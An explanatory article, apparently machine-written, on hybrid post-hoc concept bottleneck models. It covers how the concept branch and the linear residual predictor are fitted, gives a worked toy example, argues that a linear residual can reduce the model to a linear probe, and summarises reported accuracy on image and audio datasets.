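# Hybrid post-hoc concept bottleneck models: adding a residual predictor to a frozen network

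## What is a concept bottleneck, and why add a residual to one?

A concept bottleneck model classifies an input, such as a photograph, in two steps. It first estimates how strongly each concept on a human-named list applies ("black wings", "hooked beak"), then predicts the class from those estimates alone. The aim is to let people read the model's reasons and correct them where they are wrong. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model (PCBM) is built from an existing network by freezing it and replacing its last layer with a small predictor that uses only concepts. The available concepts are often too few for the task, so the hybrid version (PCBM-h) adds a residual predictor, which takes the network's raw features as input and adds its output to the prediction.

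### The parts of an image classifier

In a network that classifies magnified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant, all the layers but the last form the backbone, which turns a photograph x into a long list of numbers called the embedding f(x). The embedding is a point in a space with one dimension per entry. Lesions that the network represents as similar lie near each other in that space, but no single entry has to correspond to anything a dermatologist would recognise.

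For each class, the last layer multiplies every entry of the embedding by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. The result is a raw score called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With a logit of 2 for malignant and 0 for benign, malignant gets a probability of about 88%. The hybrid model combines its two predictors by adding their logits for each class before applying softmax.

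A linear probe is a new last layer trained on a frozen backbone, which takes little compute. The term comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which found that classes become steadily easier to separate with a linear classifier at deeper layers of a network. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), which introduced the PCBM and the PCBM-h, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou took a backbone trained on one collection of skin images and fitted a probe to 2,000 images from another, 400 of them malignant. The probe was their baseline because it gives the accuracy available from the embedding without a concept bottleneck. However, a doctor can do little with its weights, because they apply to embedding dimensions that have no names.

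### Predicting through named concepts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea by showing how to build it into an ordinary neural network. They resized one layer so that it had one unit per concept, and added a training penalty whenever a unit's output differed from the human label for its concept. They tried this on grading arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and on identifying 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs using 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape.

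The design can make predictions easier to interpret and correct. In the bird model, the second step was a single linear layer, so each species had one weight per attribute, showing which attributes counted for or against it. The knee model used a small three-layer network for this step, so its weights couldn't be read this way. A radiologist who recognises that a supposed bone spur is an imaging artifact can correct the model's estimate and rerun the second step. Koh and colleagues simulated this by substituting the true values. On the knee x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3. When they made the knee model's second step linear, its weights became readable but corrections helped less, and they could not explain why.

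Training a concept bottleneck requires people to mark every concept on every training image, which comes to some 1.3 million yes-or-no judgements for 112 attributes across the whole bird collection. The bottleneck can also reduce accuracy. Koh and colleagues saw no loss on the x-rays, but on the birds a standard network misclassified 17.5% of test images, against about 24% for the two bottleneck versions that learned the concepts without regard to the species. A third version reduced the error to 19.9%, but only by learning concepts and species together, which let the species task reshape the concepts.

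### Finding a concept in a frozen network

Much of the labelling becomes unnecessary if a trained network already represents the concept as a direction in its embedding space. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes how to find such directions. To find the one for "striped", you run pictures of striped things and random pictures through the network, then train a linear classifier to tell the two groups of embeddings apart. The concept vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points toward the striped side. An image's concept score is how far its embedding points along this vector. Kim and colleagues used these vectors to measure how sensitive a network's "zebra" logit is to stripes.

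Yuksekgonul and colleagues turned the vectors into a bottleneck. For each concept, they needed only 50 pairs of images, with the concept present in one image of each pair and absent from the other. These images could come from a different dataset than the one used for the task. The full set of vectors is the model's concept bank.

The other way to get a concept vector needs no example images. It uses CLIP, an image network and a text network that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For each batch of N images and N texts, training pulls the embeddings of the N true pairs together and pushes those of the N² − N false pairs apart, so images and text end up in one shared space. If CLIP's image network is the backbone, the text embedding of the word "stripes"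 can serve as the concept vector for stripes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took concept names from ConceptNet, a public graph of everyday knowledge that includes facts such as a cat having whiskers. They warn that CLIP is less reliable on specialist terms such as "blue whitish veil", a possible sign of melanoma, and they used labelled images for their skin-lesion model.

Neither method guarantees that the vector measures the concept it is named after. A linear classifier returns a vector even when trained on random pictures, so Kim and colleagues retrained each vector many times, typically 500, and discarded concepts whose results were inconsistent. Vectors for related concepts also overlap. Kim and colleagues give brown hair and black hair as an example, and *Explaining Explainability* (2024) lists this entanglement among the general properties of concept vectors.

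Concept vectors learned from borrowed example images can also work less well on the task's own images. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) measured this in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, using synthetic pictures of coloured and textured shapes whose true concepts are known. Vectors learned from images that looked different from the task's images recognised their concepts 98% of the time on images like those they were learned from, but 77% of the time on the task's images.

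Koh and colleagues had already raised two objections to reading concepts out of a network after training. The first was that it is less accurate. Linear probes on their standard bird network got 9% of concept labels wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. The second was that finding a direction for "bone spur" does not let anyone use it to change the prediction, because the network does not compute its answer from that direction. A PCBM removes the second objection because its last layer takes only the concept scores as input, but the objection about accuracy still applies.

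### Incomplete concept sets

A concept bottleneck model predicts using only the information in its concept scores. A concept set is incomplete if it lacks some of the information the task needs. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced a completeness score, which measures how well one can recover a model's predictions from the concept scores alone.

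For skin lesions, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built their model on eight concepts from Derm7pt, a dermatology dataset, and mention that a concept library may lack some lesion descriptors. The supplement to *Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis* lists twelve concepts for the same dataset, including regular and irregular vascular structures and regular and irregular pigmentation, so at least four of the twelve are missing from the eight-concept bank. If irregular blood vessels are the sign that identifies a particular melanoma, and the bank has no vector for them, the PCBM's prediction can reflect them only to the extent that its other concept scores vary with them.

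How much missing concepts hurt performance depends on the task. The eight concepts were nearly enough for the images the lesion network was trained on, but a bank of 170 general visual concepts was far from enough for a task with 100 classes of everyday things.

Two formal definitions of completeness are in use. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept set C as incomplete when H(Y | C) > 0, meaning that some uncertainty about the class Y remains even when the true value of every concept is known. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines a set as complete when I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, meaning that the image X adds almost no information about the class once the concepts are known. Some lesions are ambiguous in any photograph and need a biopsy. For these,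 H(Y | C) stays above zero however many concepts are added, while I(Y; X | C) can still fall to zero. This difference matters for the residual because only I(Y; X | C) measures what another predictor could recover from the same image.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets are usually incomplete outside benchmarks. Concept labels are expensive, and it is hard to know in advance which concepts a future task will require. For example, a list without "scales" will work for many animals but fail on reptiles. Generating concepts automatically has not solved the problem, since models built this way still tend to perform worse than unrestricted networks.

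### What the residual adds and what it bypasses

One response is to let some information go around the concepts. Koh and colleagues suggested this in 2020, as a "side channel" from the input straight to the class, and named its drawback at once: the side channel may be making implicit use of the very concept that a user wants to change. The PCBM-h is a design of this kind. Its concept branch is an ordinary PCBM. With that branch fixed, the residual predictor learns from the whole embedding to reduce the errors that remain. For a class k, with concept scores s₁, s₂ and so on, the sum is

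logitₖ = (wₖ₁s₁ + wₖ₂s₂ + … + bₖ) + rₖ(f(x)),

where the bracket is the concept branch, each w is a concept weight, bₖ is a constant and rₖ is the residual predictor's contribution.

Users can change the bracket in two ways. An intervention changes a concept score s for one input, which alters the logit of every class that gives the concept any weight. For example, a dermatologist who sees that a high "blue whitish veil" score comes from glare on the lens can lower that score. An edit changes a concept weight w, which alters the logit of one class on every input. If all the training photographs of tables also had a dog in them, the class "table" may have acquired a large positive weight on "dog", and setting that weight to zero stops "dog" from affecting the "table" logit for all future images. Yuksekgonul and colleagues present such edits as a main benefit of the PCBM, because earlier work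 on bottlenecks had only shown how to fix predictions one at a time.

Neither operation involves rₖ(f(x)). The dermatologist's correction does not change the embedding of the glare-struck photograph, so the residual predictor still adds the same amount, including any contribution from the glare. A list of concept weights does not describe that amount either. The form of the model also does not restrict the residual to information missing from the concept bank, which is what Yuksekgonul and colleagues hypothesised it would supply. The residual reads the entire embedding, including the information behind the concept scores.

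*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) counts the PCBM-h among the residual designs and describes an unconstrained residual pathway as inscrutable and liable to weaken interventions. Verghese and colleagues construct cases in which correcting a wrong concept value, while leaving the residual unchanged, makes the prediction worse on average.

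Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a bypass doesn't have to do this kind of damage. He trained a different hybrid on birds, with 22 concepts and 500 unlabelled units beside them, and penalized any error the model still made when all the concepts had their true values. The hybrid was far more accurate than a strict bottleneck with the same 22 concepts, and the penalty kept it responsive to corrections. Large hybrids trained without the penalty barely responded. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fit the residual predictor of a PCBM-h without such a penalty.

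## How is a hybrid post-hoc concept bottleneck built and fitted?

To build a PCBM-h, Yuksekgonul and colleagues first find the concept vectors, then fit the concept branch, and finally fit the residual predictor. Each step leaves the earlier results unchanged, and the backbone stays frozen throughout.

### Concept scores

To find a concept vector from labelled images, Yuksekgonul and colleagues use a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the flat boundary with the widest gap between the two groups of embeddings. If cᵢ is the vector for concept i, the concept score of an image x is

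sᵢ(x) = (f(x) · cᵢ) / ‖cᵢ‖².

The dot product f(x) · cᵢ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing it by ‖cᵢ‖², the squared length of the concept vector, gives the score sᵢ(x). The point nearest to f(x) on the line through the origin and cᵢ is sᵢ(x) times cᵢ. The score is negative when the embedding points away from the concept.

Doubling the length of a concept vector halves its scores, so a score of 2 on one concept and 1 on another doesn't mean the first applies more strongly. The formula also treats each concept separately, so when two concept vectors overlap, the same part of the embedding counts toward both scores.

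This step doesn't use the class labels, and later steps don't change the vectors, so a vector that measures the wrong thing stays in the model. High accuracy doesn't rule this out, because Schmalwasser and colleagues found that even random vectors can give competitive accuracy. They explain that if the embeddings vary along only m independent directions, each embedding can be reconstructed exactly from its scores on m random vectors, so a classifier can work from those scores.

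### The concept branch

Any model that people can read could serve as the concept branch, including a decision tree. Yuksekgonul and colleagues chose a linear one, with logits Ws(x) + b, where s(x) is the list of concept scores, W holds one weight per concept and class, and b holds one constant per class. With N concepts and K classes, they choose W and b to minimise

average of L(Ws(x) + b, y) + (λ / NK) · Σ [α|w| + (1 − α)w²].

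The average runs over the task's training images x and their class labels y, and the sum runs over all weights w in W. L is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. The second term is an elastic-net penalty, where λ sets its strength and α sets the mix of its two parts.

The w² part of the penalty shrinks large weights but rarely makes any of them exactly zero. The |w| part adds the same penalty for every unit of weight, so a concept that doesn't reduce the loss by at least that much gets a weight of exactly zero. Yuksekgonul and colleagues set α to 0.99, so the penalty consists almost entirely of the |w| part. This keeps the list of active concepts short enough to read. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, a bank of 170 concepts gives 17,000 weights, which is too many for a person to check.

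Dividing by NK weakens the penalty on each weight as the model grows. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used λ = 2 for both tasks, so λ/NK is 0.125 for the skin-lesion model (eight concepts and two classes) but only about 0.0001 for CIFAR-100. For the second collection of skin images, they lowered λ to 0.001. They tuned λ for each task on held-out training images, but the best value for accuracy may not give the most readable weights. In the notes to their code, they admit that choosing a value can be tedious and suggest trying different values of λ and α and looking at the resulting concept weights.

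### The residual predictor

The third step freezes W and b and adds a linear function of the whole embedding, r(f(x)) = Wᵣf(x) + bᵣ. It uses the same images and labels as the second step, and minimises

average of L(Ws(x) + b + Wᵣf(x) + bᵣ, y) + 0.01 · ‖Wᵣ‖²

by changing only Wᵣ and bᵣ. The last term is an L2 penalty, the sum of the squared residual weights times 0.01. It keeps these weights from growing large, but it doesn't make them sparse. Yuksekgonul and colleagues leave this term out of their formula and give it only in their list of training settings.

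The word "residual" comes from regression, where you can fit a second model to the differences between the true values and a first model's predictions. Classification has no such differences to fit, so the concept branch's logits stay fixed and the residual predictor learns what to add to them.

Training still concentrates on the concept branch's errors. For each image, it adjusts the residual's output for class k in proportion to yₖ − pₖ, where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and pₖ is the hybrid's current probability for class k. If the concept branch already gives the correct class a probability of 99%, the image hardly affects the residual. The adjustment to the correct class's output is 90 times as large when that probability is 10%.

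### Settings and pseudocode

Yuksekgonul and colleagues used the settings below. Scikit-learn is a Python library, Adam is a standard method for adjusting weights step by step, and an epoch is one pass through the training images.

| Part | Training data | Method | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept vectors | 50 pairs of images per concept | Linear SVM | The SVM's own |
| Concept branch | The task's images and class labels | Scikit-learn's SGDClassifier, at most 5,000 steps | Elastic net, α = 0.99, λ tuned for each task |
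| Residual predictor | The same images and labels | Adam, learning rate 0.01, 10 epochs | L2, strength 0.01 |

In pseudocode, the whole procedure with labelled concept images is:

```
freeze backbone f

# 1. concept bank
for each concept i:
    fit a linear SVM: f(images with i) against f(images without i)
    c[i] = vector perpendicular to the SVM's boundary

# 2. concept branch
s(x)[i] = dot(f(x), c[i]) / dot(c[i], c[i])
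fit W, b to minimise
    mean cross_entropy(W s(x) + b, y) + elastic_net(W)
freeze W, b                      # this is the finished PCBM

# 3. residual predictor
fit W_r, b_r to minimise
    mean cross_entropy(W s(x) + b + W_r f(x) + b_r, y) + 0.01 * sum(W_r^2)
```

The released code puts the second and third steps in separate scripts. The hybrid script requires the saved file of a finished PCBM, so the second step has to run before the third.

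The published settings and code don't fully specify how to rebuild the model. The settings list two different values of λ for CIFAR-10, the ten-class version of CIFAR-100. The example command for the bird concepts uses 100 samples per concept, while the commands for the other banks use 50. When Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues repeated the experiments for *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), they had to add implementations that the original code lacked.

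### A toy model

In this example, a model small enough to work out by hand decides whether a photograph contains a table. It needs only one logit because there are only two possible answers. A positive logit means the model predicts "table", and the probability it assigns to that answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)).

The embedding has three entries, which stand for flat top, dog and wood grain. The concept bank covers the first two, with concept vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so the two concept scores are just the first two entries of the embedding. No concept covers wood grain. Most of the tables in the training photographs had a dog beside them, and the model has learned to treat a dog as evidence of a table. Its weights are:

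| | Flat top | Dog | Wood grain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept weight | 1.0 | 0.8 | none |
| Residual weight | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

All the constants are zero. Input A is a photograph of a table with a dog, and its embedding is (1, 1, 0.5). The two branches contribute

- concept branch: 1.0 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8
- residual predictor: 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.15

The logit is 1.8 + 1.15 = 2.95, so the model correctly predicts that the photograph shows a table, with a probability of about 95%.

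Input B is a photograph of a table without a dog. Its embedding is (0.3, −1, 0.1): the flat top is only partly visible, there is little wood grain, and the dog score is negative because the embedding points away from "dog". This time the contributions are

- concept branch: 1.0 × 0.3 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.5
- residual predictor: 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.35

The logit is −0.85 and the probability of a table is about 30%, so the model misses the table. The missing dog lowers the logit twice, by 0.8 in the concept branch and by 0.5 in the residual predictor.

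The residual predictor learned the same false association as the concept branch because the training set contained few photographs like B. With enough of them, it could have learned to correct this mistake. At the start of the third step, before the residual adds anything, the concept branch gives B a 38% probability of being a table and A an 86% probability. The errors are 0.62 and 0.14, so B would push the residual's output more than four times as hard as A. B's dog entry is negative, so raising B's logit means lowering the residual weight on "dog".

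### Why the concept branch comes first

In the toy model, a unit of weight on "dog" has the same effect on the logit whether it sits in the concept branch or in the residual predictor. All three of these models therefore give the same logit for every possible photograph:

| Concept weights (flat top, dog) | Residual weights (flat top, dog, wood grain) |
| --- | --- |
| (1.0, 0.8) | (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) |
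| (0, 0) | (1.2, 1.3, 0.9) |
| (−1, 2) | (2.2, −0.7, 0.9) |

A user who reads the concept weights would draw a different conclusion from each row. In the second row, neither concept seems to matter, and in the third, a flat top seems to make an object less likely to be a table.

The same freedom exists in any PCBM-h with a linear residual, because each concept score is a linear function of the embedding. The sum of the two branches is therefore no more expressive than a linear probe. If you raise the weight of concept i for class k by δ and subtract δcᵢ/‖cᵢ‖² from the residual weights for that class, every logit stays the same. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the logits, so it is the same for every such split between the branches.

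The concept branch learns its weights before the residual predictor exists, so it has to explain as much as it can alone.

If you fitted both branches at once, the penalties would determine how each direction's weight is split between them. Suppose the penalty is p times the absolute value of each concept weight plus q times the square of each residual weight. For a direction with total weight t, the penalty is smallest when the residual weight is p/(2q), or t if that is smaller, and the concept weight is the remainder. In the toy model, the total weights are 1.2 for flat top and 1.3 for dog. With p = q = 0.01, the residual weight is 0.5 for each, which leaves concept weights of 0.7 and 0.8. If p rises to 0.03 and q stays at 0.01, p/(2q) becomes 1.5, which is more than either total. Both concept weights then drop to zero, while the predictions stay exactly the same.

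*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) nevertheless describes the residual version of a PCBM as jointly fitted. A sigmoid first maps each concept score to the range from 0 to 1. A single classifier then takes the scores and the embedding together as input and learns a weight for each entry. Its logits are still the sum of a concept part and an embedding part, but it learns both sets of weights at the same time instead of fixing the concept weights first. Because the sigmoid is nonlinear, moving weight between the two parts now changes the logits. However, a sigmoid is almost linear near its midpoint, so much of the ambiguity remains. A model built from this description would have different concept weights from the PCBM.

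(For ordinary concept bottlenecks, "sequential" and "joint" refer to whether a network learns its concepts before the classes or together with them. A PCBM-h is sequential in that sense too.)

Because the residual is fitted after the concept weights, a PCBM-h has the same concept weights as the PCBM it started from, and any list or chart of them stays correct. You can also remove the residual at any time to recover the original PCBM. In the toy model, this leaves logits of 1.8 for A and −0.5 for B, which come from a classifier trained to do the task with concepts alone. Removing the residual after a joint fit might leave a useless model. For example, the model in the second row of the table would give every photograph a logit of zero.

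However, Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that adding the residual predictor may change a concept's net effect. In the toy model, the displayed weight for "dog" is 0.8, but its full effect on the logit is 1.3 per unit.

The way the model learns gives two reasons to expect such differences. One is that the concept branch is fitted without the missing concepts. If wood grain is missing and tends to occur with flat tops, the weight on "flat top" will include some of the effect of wood grain. The residual predictor can later learn that effect directly, but it can't reduce the inflated concept weight. It can only offset it with a negative weight of its own on "flat top".

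The other is the elastic-net penalty. When the second step ends, slightly increasing the magnitude of each active concept's weight would still reduce the loss on the training images, and only the penalty prevents this. The third step isn't subject to that penalty when it uses the same concept from the embedding, so its first adjustments tend to add to the concept's existing effect. It can also bring back concepts with a weight of zero if they carry some useful information, but too little to outweigh the penalty in the second step.

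### Earlier models with a readable part and a black box

Yuksekgonul and colleagues took the idea of fitting residuals from semiparametric statistics, and cite *Nonparametric and Semiparametric Models*, a 2004 textbook by Härdle, Müller and colleagues. A semiparametric model combines a part that has a fixed form and a few parameters with a part whose form is left open. A simple example is the partially linear model,

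outcome = βx + m(z) + noise,

where β is an ordinary regression coefficient and m can be almost any smooth function. You can read β as the effect of one more unit of x, but no single number sums up m.

Sani, Nabi and colleagues used this structure in *A Semiparametric Approach to Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) to predict how many hours heart-surgery patients would spend in intensive care. The readable part was a linear function of nine features, such as diabetes and emergency status, from a risk score surgeons already knew. The other part combined ten more features, such as blood products used during the operation, into a single number and passed it through an unrestricted curve. On 849 test patients, the typical error was 53.7 hours, compared with 55.9 for linear regression and 54.6 for a random forest, a black-box model made of many decision trees.

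This model assigns each feature to either the readable part or the black box. Diabetes goes to the readable part, so the black box never receives it as an input, although it may receive features correlated with it. The residual predictor of a PCBM-h isn't restricted in this way, because it takes the whole embedding as input.

Sani and colleagues also fit their model differently. They start with the coefficients from a linear regression on all the features, then adjust both parts together while keeping the readable coefficients within a chosen distance of their starting values. Because the first regression includes the other features, the readable coefficients don't have to account for those features' effects, unlike the concept weights of a PCBM. Eight of the nine coefficients ended up within half an hour of their values in a linear regression. The exception was hypertension, which went from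 −1.9 to +1.8, so a reader of this model could still be misled about that feature.

*Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same features in both parts of the model. The readable part gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results, and a set of decision trees accounts for interactions between features. In the paper's example, the model predicts that someone earns $150,000. It attributes $40,000 of this to a PhD, $80,000 to a computer science degree and $20,000 to working in California, and the trees add $10,000 for the combination.

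PIE learns both parts together. Training alternates between adjusting the curves and adding a tree, with a penalty on each part. Trees can also represent the effect of a single feature, so the penalties influence which part captures that effect, much as they would in a jointly fitted PCBM-h. However, the trees can model interactions between features, which the curves cannot. In a PCBM-h both parts are linear, and the residual predictor adds only the ability to use directions outside the concept span.

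Wang and colleagues describe the model by Sani and colleagues as built in a single pass, with the readable part first and the black box second, but Sani and colleagues' own procedure repeatedly adjusts the two parts together. The description does fit PCBM-h, which followed a year later.

Another approach is to divide the inputs between two models. In *Hybrid Predictive Model*, Wang and Lin (2019) start with a finished black box and use a readable model for the inputs it can handle with little or no loss of accuracy. In one version, an input that satisfies any rule on a first list gets a positive prediction, an input that satisfies only rules on a second list gets a negative one, and the black box predicts the rest. They call the share of inputs that the readable model handles the hybrid's "transparency". For those inputs, the rule is the complete reason for the prediction. A PCBM-h adds the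 residual predictor's output to the logits of every image, so its readable part is never the complete reason for a prediction.

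## Does the residual recover the original model's accuracy, and what does that prove?

In the original experiments on six datasets, the residual predictor recovered 76% to 94% of the performance a network loses when a concept branch replaces its last layer. A PCBM-h can therefore be nearly as accurate as the model it came from. But a linear residual can also bring a concept branch with random weights close to the original model's accuracy, so a PCBM-h's accuracy is not evidence that its concepts are good.

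### The original results

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared the original model, the PCBM and the PCBM-h using a different measure for each kind of task. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the bird dataset CUB, they reported accuracy, the share of test images a model classifies correctly.

The metric for the two skin lesion datasets, HAM10000 and ISIC, is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant lesion gets a higher malignancy score than a randomly chosen benign one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Accuracy would be misleading here because 400 of the 500 ISIC test images are benign, so a model that calls every lesion benign would be 80% accurate. The 100 malignant and 400 benign images form 40,000 malignant-benign pairs, and an AUROC of 0.736 means that the model ranks about 29,400 of them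 correctly.

COCO-Stuff contains photographs of everyday scenes, and the model has to decide for each of 20 objects whether a photograph shows it. The measure is mean average precision (mAP). To calculate the average precision for wine glasses, you sort the test images from highest to lowest "wine glass" score and go down the list. At each image that shows a wine glass, you note what share of the images so far show one. If only the first and fourth images do, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and their average is 0.75. The mAP is the mean of the average precision over all 20 objects.

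| Dataset and measure | Concepts | Original model | PCBM | PCBM-h | Share of gap recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 170 | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 | 85% |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 170 | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 | 88% |
| COCO-Stuff, mAP | 170 | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 | 93% |
| CUB, accuracy | 112 | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 | 92% |
| HAM10000, AUROC | 8 | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 | 94% |
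| ISIC, AUROC | 8 | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 | 76% |

The last column shows the residual's gain in accuracy as a share of the gap between the PCBM and the original model. On CIFAR-100, the gain is 0.680 − 0.520 = 0.160 and the gap is 0.701 − 0.520 = 0.181, so the residual recovers 88% of the gap.

Some of these percentages are very uncertain. The PCBM and PCBM-h figures are means over 10 runs with different random seeds, and on ISIC the standard error of the PCBM-h's mean is 0.056, almost as large as the 0.065 the residual added. The CIFAR results are much more precise, with standard errors of 0.005 or less, and they show that the recovery is incomplete. On CIFAR-10, the hybrid misclassifies 12.9% of the test images, compared with 11.2% for the original model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that the PCBM-h matches the original model on every dataset, which overstates its accuracy on CIFAR.

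The residual adds 0.160 to accuracy on CIFAR-100, but some of that gain may come from information that the 170 concepts do contain and that the elastic-net penalty kept the concept branch from using. The gain therefore doesn't measure how much information the concepts lack.

The "original model" also differs between datasets. For CIFAR, COCO-Stuff and ISIC, it is a linear probe on the same frozen backbone. For CUB and HAM10000, it is a finished network that someone else had trained on that dataset.

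The bird network classified only 61.2% of the test images correctly. The standard network that Koh and colleagues trained on the same birds reached 82.5%, and their concept bottlenecks reached between 76% and 80%. A PCBM-h can thus match its original model and still be much less accurate than an ordinary concept bottleneck with a better backbone.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also trained an ordinary concept bottleneck on their own frozen bird network. The bottleneck reached 62.9% accuracy, slightly above the PCBM-h and the original network, but it needed about 20 times as many concept labels as the PCBM to match the PCBM's accuracy.

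### Larger concept banks from CLIP

For the three datasets with a CLIP backbone, Yuksekgonul and colleagues also built concept banks from text. They searched ConceptNet and found 206 concepts for CIFAR-10, 527 for CIFAR-100 and 822 for COCO-Stuff.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | COCO-Stuff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.888 | 0.701 | 0.770 |
| PCBM, 170 concepts from labelled images | 0.777 | 0.520 | 0.741 |
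| PCBM, concepts from text | 0.833 | 0.600 | 0.755 |
| PCBM-h, 170 concepts from labelled images | 0.871 | 0.680 | 0.768 |
| PCBM-h, concepts from text | 0.874 | 0.691 | 0.769 |

The text concepts roughly halved the accuracy gap between the PCBM and the original model on all three datasets, which left less for the residual to recover. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy gain from adding the residual fell from 0.160 to 0.091. The hybrid's accuracy hardly changed, rising by 0.011 on CIFAR-100 and by less on the other two datasets.

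The text concepts may produce better PCBMs because they suit the tasks better, since the searches started from the class names. The larger number of concepts may also help. The CLIP embedding has 1,024 dimensions, and a bank of 170 vectors gives the classifier access to at most 170 of them, while a bank of 527 gives it access to at most 527. Yuksekgonul and colleagues changed the number, source and relevance of the concepts together, so their comparison can't separate these explanations.

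### Why a linear residual can recover the accuracy

A PCBM-h with two linear branches is no more expressive than a linear probe, and it is no less expressive either. To see why, let Q be the matrix whose row i is cᵢ/‖cᵢ‖², the concept vector divided by its squared length. The list of concept scores is then s(x) = Qf(x), and the hybrid's logits are

Ws(x) + b + Wᵣf(x) + bᵣ = (WQ + Wᵣ)f(x) + (b + bᵣ).

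The right-hand side is a linear probe with weights WQ + Wᵣ. Conversely, given any linear probe Af(x) + a, you can choose

Wᵣ = A − WQ and bᵣ = a − b,

and the hybrid produces exactly the probe's logits for every image.

For any W and Q, even if the concept vectors and their weights are random, the residual can cancel the whole concept branch and replace it with a linear probe. Without a penalty on the residual, the lowest training loss a PCBM-h can achieve is therefore that of a linear probe, whatever the concept branch. Training can get arbitrarily close to it because the loss is convex in Wᵣ and bᵣ and so has no poor local minima.

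In practice, Yuksekgonul and colleagues train the residual for only 10 epochs and with a penalty of 0.01 · ‖Wᵣ‖². If A stands for the hybrid's total weights, WQ + Wᵣ, this penalty equals

0.01 · ‖A − WQ‖².

An ordinary L2 penalty on a linear probe, 0.01 · ‖A‖², pulls the probe's weights toward zero. The PCBM-h is the same probe, except that its penalty pulls the weights toward those of the concept branch. Short training has a similar effect because the residual starts small and has limited time to grow.

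The toy table detector shows how much the penalty matters. Its total weights are 1.2 for flat top, 1.3 for dog and 0.9 for wood grain. With concept weights of 1.0 for flat top and 0.8 for dog, the residual weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the penalty is 0.01 × (0.04 + 0.25 + 0.81) = 0.011. If the concept weights were −5 and 7 instead, residual weights of 6.2, −5.7 and 0.9 would still give the same logit for every photograph. But the penalty would be 0.72, which is more than the cross-entropy loss of a model that gives both answers a probability of 50% (0.69). Training would therefore produce smaller residual weights, which would only partly correct the nonsensical concept weights.

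A penalised hybrid can thus benefit from a good concept branch, which may be why the CIFAR-100 hybrid did slightly better with text concepts, but it doesn't need one. If every concept weight is zero, the hybrid is a linear probe with an L2 penalty. For CIFAR, COCO-Stuff and ISIC, the original model is also a linear probe on the same embedding, so a hybrid with no concepts would recover the whole gap, apart from the effect of small differences in training. Recovered accuracy is therefore not evidence for the concepts, or for the hypothesis that the residual supplies what the concept bank lacks, because a residual that replaced the concept branch entirely would recover just as much.

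On CIFAR-100, the PCBM-h's accuracy is 0.021 lower than that of a probe it could represent exactly, so the shortfall comes from how the residual was fitted, not from a limit of the design.

The hybrid is equivalent to a linear probe only if the concept branch is linear. If the branch is a decision tree, or if it first passes the concept scores through a sigmoid, the hybrid can represent functions that a linear probe can't. But it is also no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as the probe, because a linear residual can't cancel a nonlinear concept branch.

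A hybrid with two linear branches may be unable to match the original model if that model applies further nonlinear layers to the embedding, as it does when the embedding comes from an early layer. This problem doesn't arise if the backbone includes everything up to an ordinary last layer, because that layer is itself a linear function of the embedding.

### When the accuracy does not come back

Midavaine and colleagues generally reproduced the findings that PCBMs preserve accuracy and don't need labelled concept datasets, but they could not reproduce the benefits of editing. They then tried the method on sound, using AudioCLIP, which extends CLIP with a third network for audio. The tasks were UrbanSound8K, which has ten classes of city noise, and ESC-50, which has 50 classes of everyday sounds. For the text concepts, they used names from the two datasets and from the AudioSet ontology, a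 hierarchy of sound categories.

| | UrbanSound8K | ESC-50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.613 | 0.670 |
| PCBM, concepts from text | 0.558 | 0.280 |
| PCBM-h, concepts from text | 0.603 | 0.280 |
| PCBM, concepts from examples | 0.411 | 0.400 |
| PCBM-h, concepts from examples | 0.462 | 0.410 |

With text concepts, the residual recovered 82% of the gap on UrbanSound8K but none of it on ESC-50. With concepts learned from examples, it recovered 25% on UrbanSound8K and 4% on ESC-50.

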